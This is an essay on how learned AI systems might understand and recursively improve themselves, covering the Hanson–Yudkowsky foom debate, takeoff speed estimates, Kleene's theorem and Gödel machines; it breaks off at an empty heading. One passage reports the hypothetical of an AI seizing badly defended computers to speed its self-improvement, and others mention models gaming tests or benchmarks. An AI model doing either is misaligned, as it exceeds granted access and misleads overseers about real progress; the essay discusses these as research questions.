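# How a learned AI system could come to understand and improve itself, and how fast it could go

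## Background: learned AI systems, self-understanding and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves itself and so becomes better at producing the next improvement. Most discussion of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses that term for a system that does at least as well as the median person across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. Building AI is a cognitive task too, so an AGI could work on its own successor, and the successor on the next. How quickly this would raise the ability of AI is an old question. It is harder to answer for today's systems because they learn their abilities from data, and nobody wrote down how those abilities work. Such a system would have to find out how it works or improve itself without knowing.

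### Neural networks and their weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as text, enters as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to each sum (such as setting negative sums to zero) and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces the output, which in a language model is a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Researchers call such systems connectionist because the weights play roughly the same role as the strengths of connections between nerve cells in a brain.

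Training finds the network's weights. They start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense. The training program gives the network an example and measures how far the output is from the correct one. It then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts every weight a little accordingly. *Understanding AI*, an online introduction, likens this process to a big loop that runs many times. Its examples are two old versions of the Llama model, with 7 billion and 70 billion weights.

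Developers usually train current models to predict what comes next in a vast body of human-produced data, then fine-tune them in several stages. Much of the fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training program strengthens whatever scored well. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a model with frozen weights. It learns nothing lasting from use unless somebody trains it again or stores the results outside it. Most working systems have a place for such storage in their scaffold, which some papers call a harness. The scaffold is an ordinary program around the model that gives it prompts, tools, a memory and a way to act.

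People write the program that trains and runs the network. It specifies the number of layers, what happens in each and how to correct the weights. An engineer can read this program, and it hardly gets longer if the network becomes ten times larger. Everything the network has learned, from French grammar to the habits of a good programmer, is stored in the weights, which are billions of numbers set by training rather than written by a person. A reader could learn almost nothing from a printout of them. A system that could read its own source code would therefore find out how it learns, but hardly anything about what it has learned.

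Earlier writers did not always expect AI systems to learn their abilities. The *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, which Anna Salamon co-wrote in 2011, distinguished transparent AI, whose programmers write its code explicitly and largely understand it, from opaque AI. It suggested that an opaque system might be a jumble of modules written by different teams. Neural networks, by contrast, are opaque because no team wrote the part that holds their abilities.

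### De novo systems and uploads

A de novo system is an AI that people build from scratch. The literature often contrasts it with an upload, or whole brain emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes emulation as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and constructing a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

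An upload would start with all the abilities of the original person. A copy of an experienced programmer could write programs on the day it first ran. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that its makers would not need to understand how the brain works as a whole, and would need only a database of low-level facts about it and the rules by which its parts change from moment to moment. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* separates scanning the brain from finding the rules by which neurons compute. Scanning shows which neurons connect to which and how strongly, which is like obtaining a neural network's weights. Without the rules, even a perfect scan is useless.

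Uploads of people are a long way off. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that models of a small worm's nervous system reproduce specific behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduce known circuit dynamics. In September 2026 people connected simulations of a newly mapped fly brain to video games, which led to talk of uploaded flies. Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not the exact strength and delay of each connection or the electrical properties of each cell.

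A de novo system has to acquire its skills. A language model acquires many of them from human writing, but that does not make it an upload. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned from one person's diary. It could imitate the style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary does not mention, it would most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Human writing can also teach a model a great deal about people and about neural networks in general, but it is a poor source of self-knowledge, because texts older than the model cannot describe what its own weights contain. An upload would have a head start in skill but not in self-knowledge, since people do not know how their own brains work either.

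Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that both de novo systems and uploads could repeatedly improve their own code, but that the process could be very fast for a de novo system and would probably be slower for an upload, because the brain's messy architecture limits how quickly anyone could improve it. By de novo systems, Eth means those whose algorithms of intelligence are devised by programmers. A learned network is also messy, so the contrast is weaker than it looked in 2017. However, a neural network's makers can change a few lines of its training program and train a new network from scratch, while nobody has a program that grows a brain.

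### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published the argument that most later discussion draws on, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many quotations omit. Good thought this was more likely than not to happen in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the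 date, but he also guessed that the first such machine would incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", the route AI research has since taken.

This argument depends heavily on the definition. A machine that surpasses everyone at everything also surpasses AI researchers at AI research, so it follows almost immediately that it could build a better machine. How a less capable machine would reach that point is a separate question. Some writers use "seed AI" for a modest system that could get there by improving its own architecture. Yampolskiy (2015) reports in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that others suspect a "Catch 22", in which the process may need greater-than-human ability to get started.

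The argument also leaves open how much better each machine would be than the one before. The philosopher David Chalmers states the missing assumption, which Yampolskiy reports as the proportionality thesis. It holds that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next AI systems. If that is true, each system designs a slightly better one, and the series continues to superintelligence. The series can level off if the difficulty of design grows faster than the designers' intelligence.

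Good does not explicitly include self-understanding in his reasoning, but the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky does in a 1966 passage that Yampolskiy also quotes. Minsky expected a rapid evolutionary process once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, and described the machine as improving "both itself and its model of itself".

### Three levels of self-change

Software that changes itself is common, and most of it has nothing to do with an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels. Self-modification changes a program without making it better. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their code to escape detection but still do what they did before. Self-improvement makes a program better at its task, as when an evolutionary algorithm tunes a program's settings against a fixed measure of success. This kind of improvement typically brings easy gains early and diminishing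 returns later. In recursive self-improvement, the system also gets better at improving itself.

An optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs and makes them faster, can process its own source code without achieving recursive self-improvement. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the compiler might gain 20% in speed from the first pass and 3% from the second, then nothing after a few more passes. The faster version still uses the same optimisation techniques as the slower one. Buying more memory does not count as recursive either, because more memory of the same type does not make a system better at improving itself. Engineering a faster type of memory would count.

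Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field, put the distinction into a formula. One round of improvement is

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where Xₖ is the thing that changes in round k, Φₖ is the feedback about how well it works, and Iₖ is the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and selects among them. If I stays the same, X may get better for many rounds and the loop is still ordinary self-improvement. The loop becomes recursive if Iₖ₊₁ is a better improver than Iₖ. A system can bring this about by rewriting the improver. It can also happen indirectly: where a language model proposes the changes, the model is part of the improver, and a model that has become a better programmer may propose better changes next time. Liu and colleagues warn against taking this for granted, because better performance at tasks does not establish that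 the ability to generate further improvements has increased.

Yampolskiy theorised that a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns. It is safer to treat open-endedness, the ability to keep finding new improvements, as a separate property, because a system may become better at improving itself for three rounds and then stop, which is called saturation. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working recursively self-improving software. By 2026 Genewein and colleagues judged that weak loops, with people still involved, were arguably already running, and that AI was speeding up AI research to some degree.

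### What a learned system can change

A learned system offers five places to intervene, and they differ in how much the system would have to know about itself.

| Part | What a change consists of | What the system would have to know about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Writing, selecting or grading the examples from which it or its successor will learn | Which problems it gets wrong, and which of its own answers are good enough to learn from |
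| Weights | Training further, or editing the numbers directly | For further training, only how well it did; for direct editing, which weights produce which behaviour and what else depends on them |
| Scaffold | Rewriting the program that supplies prompts, tools and memory | Where it tends to go wrong at work, and which tools or reminders would help |
| Training program | Changing the network's layout or its learning procedure, then training a successor | How systems of its kind learn, well enough to guess which change will help |
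| Hardware | Designing better chips for it to run on | Which calculations take most of its time, and where it waits for data |

Only editing weights directly requires detailed knowledge of what the network has learned. Ordinary training changes every weight without such knowledge, because the program calculates the direction of each small change from the measured error. Whatever method a system uses to change itself, it would help to know the source of a weakness. Liu and colleagues point out that a weakness may come from any component or from interactions between several, so a system can easily repair the wrong one.

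Self-understanding here means knowing one's own workings well enough to predict what a change to them would do. A system might get some of this knowledge by introspection, using access to its own internal states, and some from outside, by reading its test results or experimenting on a copy of itself, as a researcher would. How much it needs depends on how it chooses changes. At one extreme, the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement, requires complete self-knowledge, according to Genewein and colleagues. At the other extreme, a system could try changes almost blindly and keep whatever scores better.

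A system that improves itself by trial and error relies less on self-knowledge and more on its evaluator, which is whatever decides if a change is an improvement: a test suite, a benchmark, a proof or a person. Genewein and colleagues regard this reliance on the evaluator as one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. A system that optimises hard against a benchmark may reach the maximum score or exploit the benchmark's flaws, and then the scores no longer guide it towards real gains. A held-out test, made up of problems the system could not see or use while it was improving, is a partial safeguard.

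### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A fast takeoff takes months or less and a slow one takes many years or decades, though there is no standard cut-off between them. The terms refer only to how long the transition takes, not to what causes it.

The length of a takeoff driven by a self-improvement loop depends on how much each round gains, how many rounds are possible, and how long each round takes, which is the generation time. Generation time varies with the part that changes. A system can rewrite its scaffold and test the result without any training, but testing a new training program requires a training run, and testing a new chip requires manufacturing it. Faster thinking shortens some of these steps more than others. Genewein and colleagues note that even digital researchers running at superhuman speed would have to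 wait for the results of larger and larger experiments.

Claims about self-improving AI, whether they rest on theory or on experiment, are easier to compare with the same four questions in hand:

1. What does the system change?
2. What does it have to know about itself to make that change, and how does it come by that knowledge?
3. Who or what judges whether the change is an improvement?
4. Does one round make the next round go better?

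## The 2008 dispute over whether an AI could read and rewrite its own mind

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about "foom", their word for a very rapid rise in the ability of a single AI system that improves itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the essays and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. Yudkowsky expected an AI to go from unremarkable to far beyond anything else on Earth within weeks or hours. Hanson objected mainly to the idea that this would happen in one place. Much of the dispute was about what an AI would know about itself. The two argued a few years before neural networks came to dominate the field, so events have since tested several of their claims.

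### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky set out the core of the argument in two essays of December 2008, "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff". It begins with the chain of causes behind any human invention. Natural selection produced the brain, the brain's way of learning and reasoning produced the scientific method, the method produced knowledge about gravity, and engineers used that knowledge to build bridges. People have greatly improved the later links, but they have never redesigned the brain. An earlier essay in the collection calls the brain a protected level, meaning that it improves other things without being improved itself.

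An AI might be able to change that level. If somebody asks it to write a chess program, the result is one more product. But suppose the task is to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI's own memory runs on the old one. It can install the new algorithm and then tackle the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest each year accumulates a return of

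y = mt

where t is time and m is a constant. If the investor buys more bonds with it, the return depends on what has already accumulated:

dy/dt = my, which gives y = eᵐᵗ

if y starts at 1. The first grows in a straight line and the second exponentially.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite itself could still stall. His example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that searched for useful rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. It improved some of these, which helped it make a few more improvements, and then it stalled. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall like this or improve too fast for people to follow. Growth at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely.

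Yudkowsky drew his evidence for this from evolution. Natural selection works without any insight, yet it produced the human brain without slowing down noticeably. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to develop from *Homo erectus* as *erectus* took to develop from its predecessor, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. If blind search did not run into sharply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, Yudkowsky saw no reason why design guided by intelligence would.

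Readers pointed out that the equation does not imply that an AI must either stall or explode, because the constant m can have any value. If ability grows 1% a day, it doubles in about 70 days, and at 1% a year it takes about 70 years. Yudkowsky argued in the comments that people can follow only a tiny part of the range of possible speeds, so an AI would be unlikely to fall within that part by chance. That is a good reply to someone who assumes a human pace out of habit, but one reader, Phil Goetz, gave a reason to expect that pace. He said people would do all the early work on the AI at human speed, and afterwards it would still depend on the human economy for parts.

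"Hard Takeoff" describes several ways progress could jump, some of which require no self-knowledge. For example, an AI that would need fifty years to make the improvements it already has in mind could take over badly defended computers or rent more. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast, the work would take five years instead of fifty.

The jump that Yudkowsky most expected would come when an AI understood AI theory as researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Being able to edit its own source code would not be enough. The researchers' knowledge helped produce the AI, and an AI without that knowledge would still need them for its next design. He guessed that this ability would appear at about the human level. In the earlier essay, he also required "full understanding of its own source code",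 and compared a weak AI to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain.

### The objection from learned systems

In a comment on "Hard Takeoff", a reader wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to imagine a mind written mostly in code. The reader expected the code of a working AI to be short and already well optimised by its human programmers, with little left to gain. The mind itself would come out of a learning process and consist of a vast number of coefficients and connections, as in a neural network, and the AI might have very little ability to reorganise them. Similarly, people nearly understand how a single neuron works but are far from understanding the whole network. Each improvement would also make the AI's network more complicated, perhaps faster than its understanding could grow.

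The reader also made a weaker argument, that understanding such a mind would require simulating all of it, which would take a bigger mind. Others replied that a mind can learn about itself without simulating itself perfectly. A mechanic can predict what a new carburettor will do without simulating every atom of the engine.

The first commenter conceded that an AI that could not improve itself could still build a better AI. Another commenter thought this defeated the objection, because it makes no difference whether an AI calls the better system "self". That is right about the speed of progress, but whether an AI improves itself or builds a successor matters for control. An AI that trains a successor has to find out what the successor wants, and the first commenter noted that this would put it in the same difficulty as its own makers.

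In the comments on "Recursive Self-Improvement", Hal Finney, a professional programmer, asked how the AI would know that a new memory algorithm was better. The algorithm might store things well but retrieve them badly, or give better answers more slowly. Yudkowsky replied that a reasonably sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and which other tasks relied on it, so it could weigh these trade-offs. He added that an AI without such insight would find it harder to rewrite itself, and human programmers "pushing it along" would probably dominate its development. He told another commenter that a badly written AI that couldn't make better than random changes would probably stay inert.

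This describes the following decade well in one respect, since neural networks had no insight into their own parts and people drove their progress. But the networks were not inert, because ordinary training relies on neither insight nor random change.

### Yudkowsky on neural networks

Yudkowsky knew this method well. "Logical or Connectionist AI?", his essay of November 2008, explains it and calls the idea obvious in retrospect. The essay disputes the reputation of neural networks as the great alternative to logic. For decades many researchers had tried to build AI out of statements such as "all humans are mortal" and rules for deriving new statements from them. Enthusiasts took the failure of these programs as a reason to believe in neural networks. Yudkowsky replied that logic and neural networks were just two designs among a huge number, and that the failure of one was no evidence about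 the other. Neural networks had by then also gone thirty years without producing general intelligence, and he drew no conclusion from that either.

So far this is sound. The later success of neural networks counts against Yudkowsky's own plans, but not against this point. In an essay of December 2008, Yudkowsky recalls being asked about using neural networks and answering "I think emphatically not". The essay lists ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. The one that most resembles what later happened was to buy a computer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural network algorithms on it. Yudkowsky granted that two others, copying the brain and rerunning evolution, would work eventually, but did not say the same of this one.

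Yudkowsky's second reason for wanting to understand an AI before building it was that its makers could not otherwise predict that it would behave well. The success of neural networks does not address this concern.

### Hanson's case for many small improvements that spread

Hanson's doubts applied regardless of how an AI's mind was built. In a later passage quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he described the disputed scenario as one in which a small team with one AI system and tiny resources by global standards finds a big innovation in AI software and quickly pulls ahead. He saw a historical test of this scenario in the work of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and a forerunner of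 the web. They had the right ideas years before others and used their tools to improve the tools themselves, but they did not become radically productive and lost most of their funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also argued that a system able to read and change all of its own mind need not have "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes". This is close to the connectionist objection, but it also applies to readable code. A programmer who inherits a large program, for example, may have permission to edit it but not understand it well enough to improve it.

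The essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, from 2023, goes through the collected debate and compares its predictions with the following fifteen years. It finds Hanson slightly ahead overall. These are the clearer cases:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | No |
| Will AI or uploads come first? | AI | Uploads, by a small margin | AI, by every sign |
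| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No, because their designs differ too much | Yes, once designs converge | Yes. Developers reuse trained networks for new tasks, and can even average the weights of two related ones |
| Do improvements in one AI project help the others? | Not much | Yes | Yes. Most of the field uses the same type of network |
| Which matters more, clever algorithms or computing power? | Algorithms. A desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a human-level mind | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Progress has depended on huge increases in computing power |

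The last row is better evidence of what people managed to do than of what is possible. Nobody has shown that a human-level mind could not run on a 2008 desktop, but someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been very surprised by the following decade. Hanson's success on sharing also has a limit, because companies can keep their methods secret, and an AI that found a big improvement might not publish it. The researcher Steven Byrnes still expects a compact brain-like learning algorithm to make a sudden difference.

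Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how much existing human knowledge an AI would need. Yudkowsky thought the right design could rediscover most of it, and later pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games. Hanson thought an AI would have to inherit large parts of human knowledge, and called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* leaves the question open, because systems like GPT-4 owe their abilities to an enormous amount of human writing. Hanson was right that inherited knowledge mattered, at least for programming. But a general learning method absorbed that knowledge from plain text, so nobody had to organise it first the way Cyc's staff organised their millions of facts.

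### The bootstrap fallacy

Eurisko, Yudkowsky's example of a program that stalled, was one of many. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that many AI researchers had come to use the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit. Researchers had tried for fifty years to build programs that learned and grew, and every one had stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. Eurisko and Lenat's AM, which looked for mathematical concepts, are the usual examples because they came closest. Programs that wrote other programs did no better, and by 2007 that line of research had largely disappeared.

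One explanation for the failures was that each success made the next one harder to find. A program of this type searches through possible additions to what it already has, and every useful one it finds gives it more parts to combine, and so more possibilities to search. A learner can narrow the search by favouring certain kinds of answer. A stronger preference makes it learn faster but reduces the range of things it can learn.

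Hall accepted that all this was true of the programs people had built, but not that it was a general law. Evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, and it did not stop at single-celled life. Each scientist can learn only so much, but the scientific community seems to have no such limit, because people with different habits of thought try different approaches until somebody gets it right. Hall therefore expected unlimited self-improvement to be possible, but only for a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. This would make takeoff slower than others feared. Hall wrote that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers".

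That last prediction was wrong, and programming became one of the first skilled occupations in which AI systems were widely useful. It is less clear how this affects the argument about the bootstrap fallacy. Neural networks went far beyond the level at which Eurisko stalled, but they did so because people supplied them with more text, more computing power and better training programs year after year. A sceptic could say that the charge still stands, since nobody has yet tested whether the improvement would continue without those people. Hall's community of scientists is not a clean counterexample either, because scientists get new information from experiments as well as from one another.

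### How neural networks learned to program

Hall expected programming to come late because the research on it was so poor. Researchers had tried to work out what a programmer does and put it into rules, whereas language models later learned it from examples. The internet holds a vast amount of code, much of it with comments on what each part is for, along with manuals, bug reports and arguments about the best solution. A network that has to predict the next piece of such text will do better if it can work out what the program is supposed to do. For example, if the text so far is a comment describing a function that sorts a list of names, followed by the function's first line, the best prediction of the rest is code that sorts names.

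Developers first gave their models some of this skill without aiming to, and then began to train for it. OpenAI's Codex (2021) was a version of GPT-3 trained further on public code. It solved about 29% of 164 short programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved almost none. Developers of later models had to decide how much code to include in the training text, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* mentions the choice between 5% and 15% as typical of the craft knowledge involved.

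Public code is full of mistakes, and a model that imitates it well learns those too. Developers therefore added practice. The model receives a problem and writes several programs, and a computer runs each of them against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning then makes programs like those that passed more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this kind of training for its R1 model in January 2025. The method suits programming unusually well because the tests take seconds and no person has to read the answer. But, as with every automatic evaluator, a model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem.

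The model never needed to know anything about its own weights during this process. It did not choose the changes to them and usually could not read the file that contained them. Yudkowsky had expected an AI to become a formidable programmer of itself by understanding how it worked, but neural networks learned to program before they had that understanding. Researchers have since learned to identify some of the concepts and steps of calculation inside a network, but nobody, including the model itself, can yet tell from a large model's weights how it programs. In one recent experiment, though, a language model with 27 billion weights did edit some of its own.

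### Reading the training program

The connectionist objection was therefore right about where the mind would be, but wrong to assume that the code would leave little to improve. The transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, dates from 2017, and people have kept finding better ways to train it. This work is recorded in ordinary programs and published papers, which a language model can read as easily as any other text. The model can suggest a different arrangement of layers or find a bug that wastes computing time. Anthropic has been measuring how much such help speeds up its own research.

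Yudkowsky's requirement that the AI should understand AI theory also seems to hold up better than the rest of his argument. A model can learn the theory from the same textbooks as a student, and because the theory applies to networks in general, it is useful even to a model that knows nothing specific about itself. Yudkowsky had conflated knowing how minds of one's own type learn with knowing what one's own mind contains, but a language model can know a good deal about the first and very little about the second.

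The missing knowledge slows self-improvement. A programmer who understands a sorting algorithm can often tell that a change will make it faster before running it. Someone changing a training program can use theory to guess whether the change will help, but has to train a network to find out. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023) makes this its main argument against a takeoff within days. For a neural network, self-improvement means designing a better network or learning procedure and then running a new training cycle, since the weights are a product of both.

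Cannell estimated that training a human-level AI would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that the world had at most a million high-end chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Using all of them, one training run would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours, and a run for the next level up perhaps ten times as long. A real cycle of improvement would take far longer, because an AI would be unlikely to get hold of all the chips, and chips spread across the world would work together much less efficiently. The number of chips has grown since 2023, which shortens these times, but each cycle would still need a training run.

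A commenter on the essay doubted that every round would need a full training run. The commenter argued that AI researchers, human or artificial, could make most of their improvements by training an existing model a little further or combining parts that already work, and do large runs only occasionally. Cannell replied that large runs would stay very important as long as models learn the way they do now, because only such runs give them new long-term knowledge. The commenter disagreed, saying that further training of an existing model also gives it lasting knowledge and runs well on existing chips.

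## A formal threshold: programs that contain a description of themselves

A language model can learn how neural networks work in general, but it has no readable account of what its own weights contain. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue that such a gap limits how far a system can improve itself. They say lasting recursive self-improvement requires introspection in a formal sense, meaning that the system can simulate its own operation from a description of itself and use the result to decide what to change. Below this "introspection threshold", they expect improvement to stall or reverse. Their argument combines John von Neumann's claim from the 1940s about machines that build machines with a theorem about computer programs that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938.

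### Von Neumann's machines

Living things have offspring as complex as themselves, and evolution has produced organisms far more complex than their distant ancestors. A machine tool, though, is more complicated than the parts it makes. In general, a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of the new machine as well as the means of building it, so complexity should fall from one generation to the next.

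In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann suggested that machines below some minimum number of parts can build only simpler machines, but that those above it can build others as complex as themselves or more so, in a process that "can become explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions, if the parts came in one or two dozen simple kinds. He admitted that he had no definition of complexity, and described it loosely as "the potentiality to do things".

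To show that complexity need not fall, von Neumann designed a machine that reproduces itself. It has three devices and a tape:

- A, the builder, follows the instructions on a tape and assembles the machine they describe from loose parts.
- B, the copier, duplicates any tape without interpreting it.
- C, the controller, switches the other two on and off.

Write d(X) for a tape that describes a machine X. Given d(X), the controller has B duplicate the tape, has A build X from one copy, and attaches the other copy to X. Now let X be the machine A + B + C itself. Then

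(A + B + C) + d(A + B + C)

builds a second (A + B + C) + d(A + B + C), which can do the same again. The tape does not have to contain a description of the tape, which would need to contain another description, and so on for ever. The machine uses one tape in two ways, as instructions to follow and as a pattern to copy.

Von Neumann then added a device D that does some other job. If the part of the tape that describes D changes at random, the offspring has a different D but can still reproduce and pass the change on. A change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. The design therefore allows inherited variation, which natural selection can act on.

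Zhang and colleagues connect the threshold with self-reproduction. But *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* says that von Neumann considered mere copying trivial, since crystals do it without becoming more complex, and that he sought the minimum complexity at which evolution by natural selection becomes possible. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, adds that von Neumann left open the minimum requirements for self-reproduction, and that Christopher Langton later showed that a machine can reproduce without being able to build every other machine.

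### Kleene's theorem and a program that prints itself

Von Neumann's double use of the tape also works in software. This line of Python prints its own text:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

Programmers call such a program a quine. The first half stores a template for the whole program under the name c, with %r marking the place where the template itself belongs. The second half replaces %r with a quoted copy of c and prints the result. (The doubled percent sign in the template prints as a single one.) The text in c corresponds to von Neumann's tape, since the program uses it once as a template and once as material to copy. The program doesn't need to read its own file, because it already contains the description.

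Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that the same can be done for any task, not just printing. Let f be any procedure that takes the text of a program and always finishes by giving the text of a program. Write p ≃ q if programs p and q do the same thing on every input. Then there is a program e such that

e ≃ f(e)

To get a quine, let f(x) be a program that prints x. The theorem guarantees a program e that does the same thing as f(e), so e prints itself. If f(x) is instead a program that counts the letters in x, then e counts its own letters.

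To prove this, for any program u, let s(u) be the program "give u its own text as input, then run whatever program comes out". You can write s(u) by pasting u into that recipe. Now let v be a program that takes a text x and returns f(s(x)), and let e be s(v). Running e first runs v on its own text, which produces f(s(v)), and then runs that program. Since s(v) is e, running e amounts to running f(e).

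A program can contain a complete description of itself, which answers part of an objection from the 2008 debate, that a mind would have to be bigger than itself to understand itself. But containing a description is not the same as understanding it. The quine reproduces every character of its text, yet it cannot predict what would happen if someone changed one.

### From printing to self-editing

Zhang and colleagues apply Kleene's theorem to simulation. Let f(x) be a program that simulates x for at most T steps. The theorem gives a program that simulates itself, which a textbook by Nigel Cutland calls "introspection". The simulated copy also begins to simulate itself, as does the copy inside that one. Each simulated step takes several real steps, so the inner copies get less far, and the limit T ends the whole process.

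A self-editing program needs two more parts. An evaluator V judges the record of the simulation, and a modifier M uses the verdict to write a changed version of the program. If simT(e) is the record of the first T steps of program e, its successor is

e′ = M(V(simT(e)))

The successor does the same to itself, and so on. The paper's main text gives a slightly different equation, e ≃ M(V(simT(e))). Taken literally, this describes a program that already behaves exactly like its edited version, so the edit could change the program's speed but not its answers. The appendix uses the form above, and Kleene's theorem applies to both forms.

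In the appendix, every such program has two parts, a body that does the work and a description of that body. Whenever the program edits its body, it also writes a new description to match, so its successor can produce its own full text. The self-reference therefore has to be set up only once. The program can even replace the core that does the editing, by storing a new core as data, handing control to it, and then overwriting the old one.

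Whether the series gets better or worse depends entirely on V and M, and Kleene's theorem provides neither.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

One way to fill in both parts is to demand mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that starts with a problem solver of any kind, which earns rewards in its environment, and a proof searcher. The machine also stores a set of axioms. These state what each hardware instruction does, what it costs, which events bring rewards, what its designers know about the environment, and the exact text of the initial software. The goal is to maximise expected utility,

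u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(L)]

which is the expected sum of the rewards r from the present time t to the end of the machine's life, L.

The searcher generates possible rewrites of the software and looks for a proof that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep searching)

The machine carries out the rewrite only when it finds such a proof. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the searcher. The proof does not require the exact value of either side of the comparison. If a rewrite would double the speed of part of the searcher, for example, it may be enough to show that the time saved over the machine's life exceeds the time the rewrite takes.

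The right-hand side includes the benefit of every rewrite that the searcher would find later. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for another, and Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal. The proof also accounts for the rewrite's effect on later rewrites, so the machine doesn't have to check separately that its new version will be good at self-improvement. The machine can change its goal, but only if the change is an improvement by the standard of the old goal. This assumes that the axioms are consistent and that the goal can be written as a formula. The optimality is also relative to the searcher the machine began with, since a better searcher might have found a better rewrite.

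More than twenty years later, no one has built a useful Gödel machine. One reason is that it must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will miss many provable ones too. AI researchers regularly adopt changes without proof because they did well in tests, which counts against Schmidhuber's reply that people cannot do much without a proof either.

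The search could also take far too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each method of proof a share of its time that shrinks rapidly with the method's length. With ten possible instructions, a method 20 instructions long gets one part in 10²⁰. If that method needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the search takes around 10²³ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps a second. The machine could replace the searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow one to find the replacement and prove it better.

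Automated provers have become much better at searching for proofs since 2003, but they don't supply the axioms. To prove that a new training method would produce a better programmer, the machine would need premises about the text the network will learn from and the tasks it will be given afterwards. Nobody knows how to state these precisely enough. Later systems named after the Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test their rewrites instead of proving that they are improvements.

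Zhang and colleagues prove that their self-editing program can make the same rewrites as a Gödel machine if V checks proofs of the inequality above and M searches for them. The guarantee of optimality then carries over because the program has Schmidhuber's requirement built in. A self-editing program with any other evaluator gets no such guarantee.

### Completeness, necessity and undecidability

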